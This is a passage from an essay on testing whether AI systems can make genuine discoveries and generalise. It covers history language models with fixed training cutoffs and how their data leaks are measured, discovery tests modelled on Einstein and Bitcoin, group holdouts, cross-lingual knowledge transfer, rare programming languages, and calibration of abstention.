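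The evaluator would have to define "equivalent" before starting. One way is to state the problem the white paper solved, which was how to stop people from spending the same digital coin twice when no central authority keeps the accounts, and have cryptographers judge whether the system's design solves it too. If the evaluator instead required a close match to Nakamoto's text, a system that found a better design would fail.

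Models with a suitable cutoff already exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918 and surveys other models of this kind. One family, ChronoGPT, has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. Economists built it to test financial forecasts with models that could not have read the outcomes. But the largest models in such yearly families have only 4 billion parameters, according to *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). A 2007 version could take the Bitcoin test, but its small size could explain a failure, so the result would be weak evidence about AI in general.

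### From Bitcoin to general relativity

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a harder test at an AI summit in New Delhi. As El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) describes it, developers would train a system on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Hassabis predicts that a system will pass within a decade.

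David Benrimoh of McGill University and four co-authors have turned a similar idea into a procedure they call the Einstein Test. Developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it. The system may learn only from that collection. The testers describe the problem as scientists of the time saw it.

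Another team acts as the system's research assistants. If the system requests the result of an experiment that was feasible in the period, the team supplies it, so the test can cover experimental sciences, which Hawkins avoids by choosing Bitcoin. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it. It fails if it asserts a wrong answer or gives up. Benrimoh and his co-authors leave some important settings to others, including the time limit, the computing budget and the number of breakthroughs a system must reproduce.

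### Building a model that stops at a date

This test doesn't work on ordinary commercial models because, as the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha points out, every current model's training data already covers relativity, evolution and calculus. Researchers have therefore started to build history language models, which they train from scratch on text from before a chosen date.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one of the largest such models. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. To check the cutoff, the researchers took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and used the model to calculate how improbable the text of each one was. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially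 those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

"Surprise" here has an exact meaning. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and the less probable the whole text is, the higher the surprise. Luo and colleagues use the same measure for their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff:

*bits per byte* = *N* / (ln 2 × *B*)

where *N* is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities and *B* is the length of the text in bytes. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits, and one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. If a 100-byte description of an event has an *N* of 83, its surprise is 83 / (0.693 × 100), or about 1.2 bits per byte.

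Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. For three history models, the event descriptions started to become harder to predict around each model's own cutoff and stayed harder to predict afterwards. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, the difficulty stayed flat, then fell slightly for recent events. This makes it less likely that the history models' results only reflect later events being described in a less predictable way.

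A rise in average surprise can't rule out leaks, though, because a few stray documents barely change an average. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models what each event was and when it happened. They dropped events whose description contained a year, then those that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could not answer, which left 1,744. Gemini also graded the answers. The strict standard required the right year and correct information beyond the wording of the question, while the relaxed standard ignored the year. A right answer counts as knowledge if the event happened before the cutoff and as a leak if it happened later.

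| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict / relaxed) | Later events recalled (strict / relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, better-scoring chat version | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

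The leak rates are small, but a low rate is weak evidence of clean training data when a model recalls little of what it was trained on. TimeCapsuleLLM shows no leaks, but it recalls almost nothing in general. TypewriterLM's 0.1% is one event out of 1,168, but the model recalls only 6.2% of the earlier events, most of which must appear in its training text. If it recalls leaked events equally badly, one visible leak suggests that about 1.4% of the later events are in its training data. The same calculation with the relaxed figures gives about 3%. Both estimates are rough.

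Individual leaks are easy to find. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed New Deal laws. It also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues call models like theirs "contamination-free by construction". That description fits the design, but talkie was evidently contaminated because their filter for anachronisms in the training text missed some. These typically come from modern documents with the wrong date and old books with a later introduction or footnotes.

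Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to serials. The library catalogue dated each serial by its first year, so volumes published decades later passed the filter. This error would be especially harmful in a test of scientific discovery. *Annalen der Physik*, the journal that published Einstein's main account of general relativity in 1916, dates from the 18th century. If a catalogue listed it by its first year, a filter set to 1911 would let in the 1916 paper, which contains the answer.

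### A cutoff that failed

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes how a cutoff can go wrong. Liu wanted a model of classical Chinese that stopped at 1840, but the digital collections he used don't give publication dates. He initially dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. That rule placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The training text was mostly from before 1644, with 20th-century material scattered through it. When Liu gave the model the names of the Qing emperors' reigns up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the next reign, which began after the cutoff.

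In a second attempt, Liu used a language model to sort the books by when they were written, deleted suspicious paragraphs, and trained a new model on the 12,262 books that remained. He tested it on chronicles compiled after 1840 that describe events both before and after that year, measuring how poorly it predicted the passages relative to a modern model. This relative measure was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For four general-purpose modern models, the same ratio was about 1.00.

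However, the ratio rose gradually, starting before 1840. The court chronicles that dominated Liu's later material ended in 1820, so the curve reflected where his sources ran out rather than a clean boundary at his chosen date. He also searched the training text for signs of late material that his cleaning rules had not looked for, and found at least four whole books that appear to date from after 1840. None of his tests on the model had revealed them. Evaluators therefore have to audit the training text itself, because a surprise curve can look convincing even when later material has leaked into the training data.

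Fine-tuning can also introduce modern influences into a model trained on old text. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its replies and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, taking the example answers used to train TypewriterLM from pre-1913 documents and allowing only words found in the source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". This keeps out modern vocabulary but makes the model somewhat less capable. On most measures of instruction following, talkie did better than the version of TypewriterLM with the fewest training examples.

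### What the first attempts can show

Michael Hla has already tried a version of Hassabis's experiment. His Machina Mirabilis project, which produced GPT-1900, aimed to rediscover relativity and quantum physics from earlier knowledge. Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* reports that the project did not succeed.

That failure is weak evidence about AI or about whether relativity was discoverable in 1900, because GPT-1900 can't do school science either. Its base version scored 23.9% on the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles). Guessing on questions with four options would give 25%. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%.

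Modern tests somewhat understate the ability of models trained on historical text. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. But the modern content of tests seems to explain only part of the gap. Levine and colleagues trained a model with the same design and amount of computing as talkie, but on modern web text. Talkie did worse on average, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap in knowledge.

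Poor scans account for some of the difference. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on machine-read old books reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised that to 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts into the text, which exposes the model to information from after its training data is supposed to end.

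Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model on the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, by summer 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

### Telling a modern model to forget

A much cheaper approach is to take a strong modern model and tell it to ignore everything after a certain date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models, using questions that each model could answer without the instruction. With a basic instruction, the models ignored later events in 65% to 81% of questions that asked about them directly. When a later event affected the right answer only indirectly, they succeeded on 39% to 62% of questions.

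Indirect knowledge is the greater danger in a test of discovery. A model told that it is 2019 might never mention a pandemic and still predict a sharp fall in air travel for 2020. Similarly, a model told that it is 1911 could avoid Einstein's name and still choose, from many possible starting points, the one it has learned will work.

Success on the indirect questions rose to between 59% and 70% when Asai and colleagues had the models first restate their cutoff and then recall relevant facts with dates. But asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success from 50.5% to 25.1%, possibly because reasoning about a question brings up more facts from after the cutoff. A system can hardly work out a theory of gravity without reasoning, so an instruction to ignore later facts is likely to fail on that kind of test. Models newer than the three tested may follow such instructions better, but they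 would still contain the later knowledge.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite known discoveries as conceptual puzzles without the usual technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solution. This prevents a model from recalling an answer by its name, but the model can still recognize a familiar problem in unfamiliar words, which good models do well.

### How much the question gives away

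Even a perfectly clean history model would be limited by the amount of text available. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT of 2022. Meta, by comparison, trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Other languages would add text, and a test on relativity would need German in particular, since Einstein and many of the physicists he read published in it. But the amount of text written before 1911 is fixed, so a history model will probably not match a frontier model unless developers find ways to make models learn much more from much less text. For now, the test is better suited to measuring whether rediscovery improves as history models grow than to judging the systems that companies say are AGI.

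The choice of question also gives away part of the answer. Nakamoto's white paper cites only eight works. One of them, Hashcash, deters spam by making each sender's computer do a small calculation, and several others are about proving when a document was created. Bringing these works together was much of Nakamoto's insight. A system that had to pick eight works from a library of 10,000 would have more than 10²⁷ sets to choose from. Many other sets might also lead to useful ideas, but giving the system the right eight spares it most of the search. By Hawkins's own standard, supplying the topic and sources makes the task less demanding than what the head of a research group does.

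The same difficulty affects Hassabis's choice of 1911. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't make the creative leap to a theory's starting assumptions. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports his concession that a model could probably derive general relativity if it were given Einstein's assumptions. But Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and by 1907 he had argued that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable from inside, say, a closed lift. A complete collection of knowledge up to 1911 includes both ideas. A system could therefore pass Hassabis's test largely by deriving the theory from assumptions it had been given, which Zahavy already thinks is probably possible, although the remaining work took Einstein years.

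Moving the cutoff back to 1904 would remove those assumptions, but the evaluator's wording could still give away part of the answer. Zahavy stresses that physics was not in crisis when Einstein was working. Newton's theory fitted almost everything, and astronomers blamed a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit on an unseen planet, Vulcan. An evaluator who asks for a new theory of gravity that explains Mercury's orbit reveals that Vulcan isn't there. Benrimoh and his co-authors ask testers to avoid such hints, but any request specific enough to have a checkable answer will contain some.

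Elon Musk objects that the test is too hard. He argues that Einstein was so exceptional that a machine that matched him would be superintelligent, not merely an AGI, according to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He is right that failing the test can't show that a system falls short of AGI, since nearly everyone alive would fail it. Passing wouldn't establish AGI either, because producing one theory of gravity doesn't show that the system could run a payroll or teach a class.

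A wider version of the test would give fewer hints and depend less on one discovery. Levine and colleagues suggest several post-1930 targets for talkie, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent and Chester Carlson's patent for photocopying. An evaluator could also ask a history model for a thousand research proposals in many fields, without naming any problem. Counting the worthless proposals would be as informative as counting those that match later discoveries.

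### New questions for current models

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 that evaluators test models on a discovery too recent to be in their training data. Evaluators don't need to train a special model for this, so they can test the strongest systems available.

Refreshed benchmarks apply this idea by adding new items at intervals. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems with their publication dates, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems published after its knowledge cutoff. Comparing a model's scores on old and new items can also give an estimate of leakage, if the evaluator allows for differences in difficulty. Suppose a model scores 85% on old items and 70% on new ones, while an older model whose training data predates both sets scores 50% and 45%. The older model's five-point drop suggests that the new items are somewhat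 harder, and the other ten points of the newer model's 15-point drop look like leakage.

The evaluator has to know the cutoff, and developers' statements about it are not always reliable. Anyone can search the training text of OLMo 2, an open model. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) reports that the model's text from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, ends on 2 November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. Text that ends early does no harm, but an undisclosed source from after the stated cutoff would invalidate the test. A cautious evaluator leaves a gap of some months after the stated date and blocks web searches, which could supply the answer during the test.

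New test questions also introduce new errors. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found that only 12 were actual physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. The rest came from ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and faulty grading. On one benchmark, a leading model's score rose from about 32% to 94.4% after the researchers removed flawed questions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second is based on only the 54 remaining questions, each counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded.

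In another test, an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that in some cases where the model disagreed with the experts' solutions, the experts found mistakes in their own calculations. Newly written problems avoid leakage, but their answer keys are less tested, so someone has to check them before the scores mean much.

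Forecasting questions prevent leaks because the answers don't exist yet. A model asked today to predict next quarter's economic growth can't have seen the figure in training. Researchers who don't want to wait often ask about past quarters instead, but then the model may remember the figure rather than predict it. *Reading or Remembering?* sets strict conditions for tests on past quarters. The model may use only the data available on the forecast date, and the evaluator scores it against the first published estimate, because statisticians later revise the figures.

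Accuracy is a poor way to detect memory, because there are too few quarters to reveal an advantage of a few per cent. *Reading or Remembering?* recommends giving the model only a date and comparing its answers with those of a reader that has no memory of the period. If the model does better with only the date, it is remembering the period. Live forecasts don't need this check, but they take months or years to score.

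### Open problems

The strongest evidence of this kind comes from problems that nobody had solved, because a training set can't contain a proof that nobody has written. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which algebraic formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. Researchers had been trying to settle it since the late 1970s. Experts had studied both problems so closely that it is hardly plausible that either had a forgotten solution in an obscure journal, as some open problems turn out to have.

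These results rule out recall of the answer, which leakage leaves as a possible explanation for most benchmark scores. The models may still have relied heavily on known techniques, but human mathematicians do too. The proofs are hard to reconcile with the view that language models only repeat their training data.

What the results don't give is a success rate. If a system has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

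1 − (1 − 0.02)^*k*

which is about 87% for a hundred attempts. A reader who sees only the finished proof can't tell this system from one that succeeds at the first try. The same applies across problems. Google DeepMind's systems solved nine open problems posed by Erdős, two of which had stood for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). Nine successes out of twenty attempts would be a very different result from nine out of a thousand.

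Failed attempts are cheap in mathematics because software can discard them. DeepMind's system checked its proofs with Lean. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, offer a way to think about fields where that isn't possible. They consider the candidates a model proposes that are plausible but not yet known to be true. If *γ* is the average probability that such a candidate is true, then

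*discoveries* / *false candidates* = *γ* / (1 − *γ*)

The model produces one falsehood for each discovery when *γ* is one half, and 99 when *γ* is 1%. A mathematician using Lean can have a computer reject those 99 overnight. A chemist who needs a month in the laboratory to test each candidate would need more than eight years. The same system could therefore be very useful in one field and nearly useless in another, even if its ideas were equally good in both.

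Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) argues that a valid proof settles a mathematical question, whereas a consistent theory of nature can still be wrong about the universe. On 25 November, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page approach to quantum gravity, developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+ reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the effort, while the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced and the mathematician Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt. No program can settle that dispute the way Lean can settle a dispute about a proof.

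People have also chosen most of the problems. In early 2026 the physicist Andrew Strominger brought OpenAI a question about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), he chose one that his group had failed to solve but understood well enough to state clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. Anthropic (2026) describes a pattern in which humans identify the problem and models simplify and generalize, and asks how far that pattern will extend. In Hawkins's terms, this is work at low or medium agency, even when the mathematics is hard.

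An evaluator could address all three gaps by fixing the problems in advance. A committee would publish a list of open questions from many fields, give every system the same budget for each, and report every attempt, including failures. In fields without a proof checker, the questions could concern experiments already under way, such as a clinical trial with results due next year. Each system would submit its prediction and reasoning before the results came in. A separate part of the test could give systems only the names of the fields and have them propose their own questions. Specialists would judge whether those questions were worth asking, without knowing which proposals came from people.

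## Testing on languages and fields left out of training

Testing a model on material published after its training keeps the answers out of the training data, but the kind of task can still be familiar. A model given last week's programming problem in Python, for example, has already been trained on a vast number of Python programs. To find out whether a system can do new kinds of task, an evaluator has to leave an entire kind of task out of training.

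### Why a random split flatters a model

Data scientists often set aside a random fifth of their data for testing. This works badly when the data contains groups of related items. Suppose an insurer has five questions about each of 200 contracts. For any test question, the chance that the other four questions about the same contract are also in the test set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The model has therefore almost always trained on that contract, and it can score well by remembering it. This makes the score a poor guide to how the model will do on contracts it has never seen, which are the ones the insurer wants to use it on.

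A group holdout, which Hawkins calls group testing, keeps each family together:

1. Define the groups by whatever will be new when the system is in use, such as the contract, the language or the field.
2. Remove one whole group from the training data, including near-copies filed elsewhere.
3. Train the model on the rest and test it on the missing group.
4. Put that group back, remove the next one and train again from scratch, until every group has had its turn.
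5. Report the average score and the score of the worst group.

A high average can hide a very low score on one group. If a model scores 90% on nine groups of 100 items each and 20% on a tenth group of the same size, its average is (9 × 90 + 20) / 10 = 83%.

The lowest of many scores is low partly by chance. If a model's true ability is 83% on all ten groups, its worst score will typically be about 77%. A worst score of 20% is far lower than chance would explain.

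The fourth step takes little time for a credit model that trains in minutes. But testing ten groups means training ten models, which isn't feasible for a frontier language model. Researchers instead withhold material when training small models, or look for groups that developers probably left out when training large ones.

### Hawkins's textbook test

To test for AGI, Hawkins proposes removing a subject from the training text in one language. An evaluator might delete everything about organic chemistry in Persian but keep the English text on the subject. In the low-agency version of the test, the evaluator asks the system to write an organic chemistry textbook in Persian. In the high-agency version, the system has to notice without being told which subjects are missing in Persian and fill the gaps. Hawkins suggests that such a system could find gaps worth filling even where the financial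 return would be low.

He doesn't specify how to grade the book. Chemistry teachers who read Persian could check it for errors and compare it with a book by an otherwise identical model whose training included the Persian chemistry texts. Without that comparison, a bad book might only show that the model is poor at writing textbooks.

The system has already read about chemistry in English, so the test measures how well it carries knowledge from one language to another. A system that wrote the book in English and then translated it into Persian would pass if it could work out Persian terms it had never seen. To test how a system handles a new field, the evaluator would have to remove that field from the training data in every language.

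### Facts that stay in one language

The experiment closest to Hawkins's design uses single facts instead of textbooks. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained on English and continued its training on Persian. In one version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned any of 437 chosen subjects, such as Albert Einstein. They tested the model in Persian on 500 facts about those subjects. For each fact, the model had to choose the true answer over four similar ones.

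| Persian text used in training | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| All sentences that mention a subject removed | 32.4% |
| Only sentences with both subject and answer removed | 40.0% |
| Nothing removed | 46.6% |
| A similar amount removed at random, facts kept | 47.2% |

Deleting text at random did no harm, so the drop to 32.4% comes from losing the facts, not from having less text. Training on the full Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points, while training with the subjects removed raised it by 6.4 points, about a third as much.

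The middle row shows that deleting the sentences that state a fact left much of it recoverable, probably because the model pieced it together from neighbouring sentences. A holdout that removes only those sentences may therefore be inadequate. The choice of wrong answers also affects accuracy, since a model can match a Persian name to an Iranian city without knowing anything about the person. When Oji and colleagues picked the wrong answers at random, accuracy with the subjects removed rose from 32.4% to 42.4%.

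Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided deletion by inventing 2,048 facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They planted each fact in the training text up to about 1,000 times in each of two languages, then fitted this equation to the test results:

*accuracy in A* = *α* + *β*ᴬ*N*ᴬ + *β*ᴮ*N*ᴮ

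where *N*ᴬ and *N*ᴮ are the numbers of times the fact appeared in languages A and B. The ratio *β*ᴮ / *β*ᴬ is the value of reading a fact in the other language, relative to reading it in the language of the test. For English and Arabic, averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. In the smaller model, a thousand readings in one language were worth about nine in the other.

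Differences in grammar or culture can't fully explain this. Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English that were identical except for the code numbers the model receives in place of words, and found no sharing between the copies at either model size. When they replaced Arabic words with English equivalents but kept the Arabic word order and grammar, the smaller model's figure rose from 0.9% to 12.6%. That is a large improvement, but most of a fact's value still did not carry over to the other language.

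These models are tiny by current standards. For larger ones, whose training data is secret, researchers rely on facts that probably appear in only one language. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman and Shaham, 2025) presents 384 questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, such as an Indonesian article on an inscription from Java. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 52.6% of the questions correctly in both the original language and another one. Of those it got right in the original language, it got 77.0% right in the others, compared with 65.0% for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

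Part of such a rise can come from better results in the original language. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by asking every question ten times in each language. It fits the line *t* = *ms*, where *s* is how often a model is right in the original language and *t* is how often it is right in another, and uses the slope *m* as the score. Two versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS both score about 0.82, although the larger one answers 25.4% of the translated questions correctly and the smaller one 18.0%. The larger model is also right more often in the original language, and about the same share of that success carries over to other languages.

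Reasoning carries over much better than facts. Across 20 models, Bajpai and colleagues found that the median slope on school mathematics rose from 0.90 in older models to 0.97 in newer ones. On a broader exam that mixes concepts and reasoning, it rose from 0.75 to 0.93, while *ECLeKTic* showed no comparable progress. The researchers caution that leakage could account for some of the gains. This is a serious possibility for the mathematics problems because they are translated from GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark that had probably leaked into earlier models' training data.

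Researchers disagree about why models fail to recall in one language facts they learned in another. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, trace the problem mainly to writing systems. After allowing for each model's general ability and its reading skill in each language, they found a shared script added 12 to 13 percentage points, while belonging to the same language family made no significant difference. Training on a few hundred examples of how names change between scripts narrowed the gap modestly, so the models already had some of the knowledge but had failed to retrieve it.

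Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that models usually have the knowledge but answer less consistently in the second language. One model, asked in other languages when an Indian organization was founded, gave dates scattered around the correct year, 1992. Combining several answers to the same question raised transfer by up to 12 points. This explanation fits large models better than the small ones that Gaber and colleagues trained, which transferred almost no knowledge between languages. The two findings are compatible if weak sharing between languages during training leaves a model able to retrieve a fact only some of the time. Evaluators should therefore ask each question several times before concluding that a fact is missing.

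### Programming without the training text

Talkie was trained on text from before 1931, which predates digital computers, so it can be tested on programming, a field missing from its training text in any language. Levine and colleagues trained pairs of models of increasing size, with one model in each pair trained on old text and the other on the modern web, and gave them a standard set of Python problems. Each prompt included some Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts per problem.

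The models trained on old text did far worse, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Their correct programs were all either one line long, such as adding two numbers, or small edits of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model given 100 attempts could also find the right one-character change by luck.

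Modern models are trained on a great deal of code, so Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tested them on programming languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has eight commands, Whitespace consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and programs in Shakespeare look like plays. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 GitHub projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% of them in any of the five rare languages tested, even with its documentation. Adding three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

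Unfamiliarity explains only part of that gap, because these languages are also awkward by design. An experienced Python programmer would struggle with Brainfuck too. A fairer comparison would need a language as convenient as Python and as rare as Brainfuck.

The results changed when models could work as agents. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let six models edit files, run their programs any number of times, and submit up to three answers per problem.

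| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% | 5.0% |
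| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 had solved none of the Whitespace problems in the earlier test. The same six agents' scores differ widely on the unfamiliar languages, but all fall between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular benchmark of Python repairs. The last column shows why the worst group's score should be reported beside the average. Sonnet averages 66.3% but nearly fails in Brainfuck.

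The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code instead of writing the unfamiliar language directly. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27. Describing the method to Sonnet in words didn't help, but giving it a library of working Python tools raised its total from 12 to 64.

Whether the detour counts as success depends on the claim. It would satisfy an employer who needs working Brainfuck, and a sensible human programmer might do the same. The scores of 29 and 27 are the relevant evidence for a claim that the model had learned to think in the new language.

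### Rare is not the same as absent

Outsiders can't see what a frontier model was trained on, so they can't confirm that a language or fact was left out. A model could learn a good deal from two thousand Brainfuck projects, and a fact missing from German Wikipedia may appear on a German travel site. Sharma and Chopra argue that developers have no commercial reason to train models on programming languages with no practical use. That argument is weaker now that a benchmark tests those languages, because developers could train on them to earn a high score.

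Evaluators can be most confident that a model hasn't seen the test material if they invent it and keep it private. But an invented language can closely resemble an existing one. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study in which worked examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%, probably because models could reuse what they knew of Python. Hawkins's complaint about synthetic puzzles also applies to invented tasks.

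Private material, such as a company's internal programming language, is more realistic, but outsiders can't check the results, and the company reveals a little of the material to the developer each time it tests a model over the internet. *LiveCLKTBench* takes its questions from recent events and checks that the model doesn't already know the subjects before testing how well knowledge transfers across five languages. Larger models transferred more, but the gains shrank as models grew.

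Researchers can verify that a group is absent from the training data only if that data is open. The release page for talkie, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers both the model and a twin trained on modern text, so other researchers can repeat the comparison. But a failure may only reflect how weak such models are, as with the Bitcoin and relativity tests.

Developers could get around this by planting invented facts, in one language only, in the training data of a frontier model. An outside auditor would choose the facts and run the test. A few thousand short documents would add almost nothing to the cost of training. The developer would have to agree before training began, and someone would have to remove the false facts from the model's answers afterwards.

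### When a system can look things up

Defenders of current systems can reply that a model with access to nearly all human text seldom needs this kind of transfer. Outside a test, nobody would remove Persian chemistry texts from the training data, and a developer who finds a gap can fill it in the next version. Bajpai and colleagues think recall without a search engine has limited practical importance, because search is easily available.

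The reply is largely right for published facts. A system that can find an English chemistry book and write good Persian can produce the textbook, whatever its training text left out. Search helps less when the system can't identify which language to search in. A German speaker who asks about the Javanese inscription will get an answer only if the system searches in Indonesian.

Many firms use internal programming languages, private file formats and office procedures that appear in no public text, so a web search can't find them. New employees learn them in their first few weeks. An evaluator can therefore let the system search the web and run programs, and still test it on something that neither will reveal, such as the rules of an office that has never put its manual online.

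## Testing whether a system knows when it may be wrong

An AI system that guesses in unclear cases may be right more often than one that refers them to staff, and still cost the firm using it more. Suppose an insurer gives the same 1,000 claims to two systems. A wrong decision costs the insurer £500 on average, and a staff review costs £20.

| | Decides every claim | Refers doubtful claims |
|---|---|---|
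| Claims decided | 1,000 | 800 |
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 8 |
| Claims referred to staff | 0 | 200 |
| Correct decisions, as a share of all claims | 95% | 79.2% |
| Cost of errors and reviews | £25,000 | £8,000 |

A benchmark that counts each referral as a failure would put the first system almost 16 points ahead. Two other figures describe the second system better: its coverage, the share of cases it decides (80%), and its selective risk, the share of those decisions that are wrong (1%). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses both measures. Evaluators need both because a system can make its selective risk very low by deciding almost no cases.

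At these prices, a referral saves the insurer money whenever the system's chance of error is above 20/500, or 4%. The system can follow that rule only if it can estimate its chance of error well.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between how confident a system says it is and how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, an evaluator asks for a confidence figure with every answer, sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, and calculates the expected calibration error:

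*ECE* = Σ (*n*ᵇ / *n*) × |*c*ᵇ − *a*ᵇ|

Here *n* is the total number of answers, *n*ᵇ is the number in bin *b*, *c*ᵇ is their average confidence and *a*ᵇ is the share that are right. The table shows the calculation for 100 invented answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 5 points | 1.5 |
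| 55% | 20 | 13 (65%) | 10 points | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **74** | | **11.0 points** |

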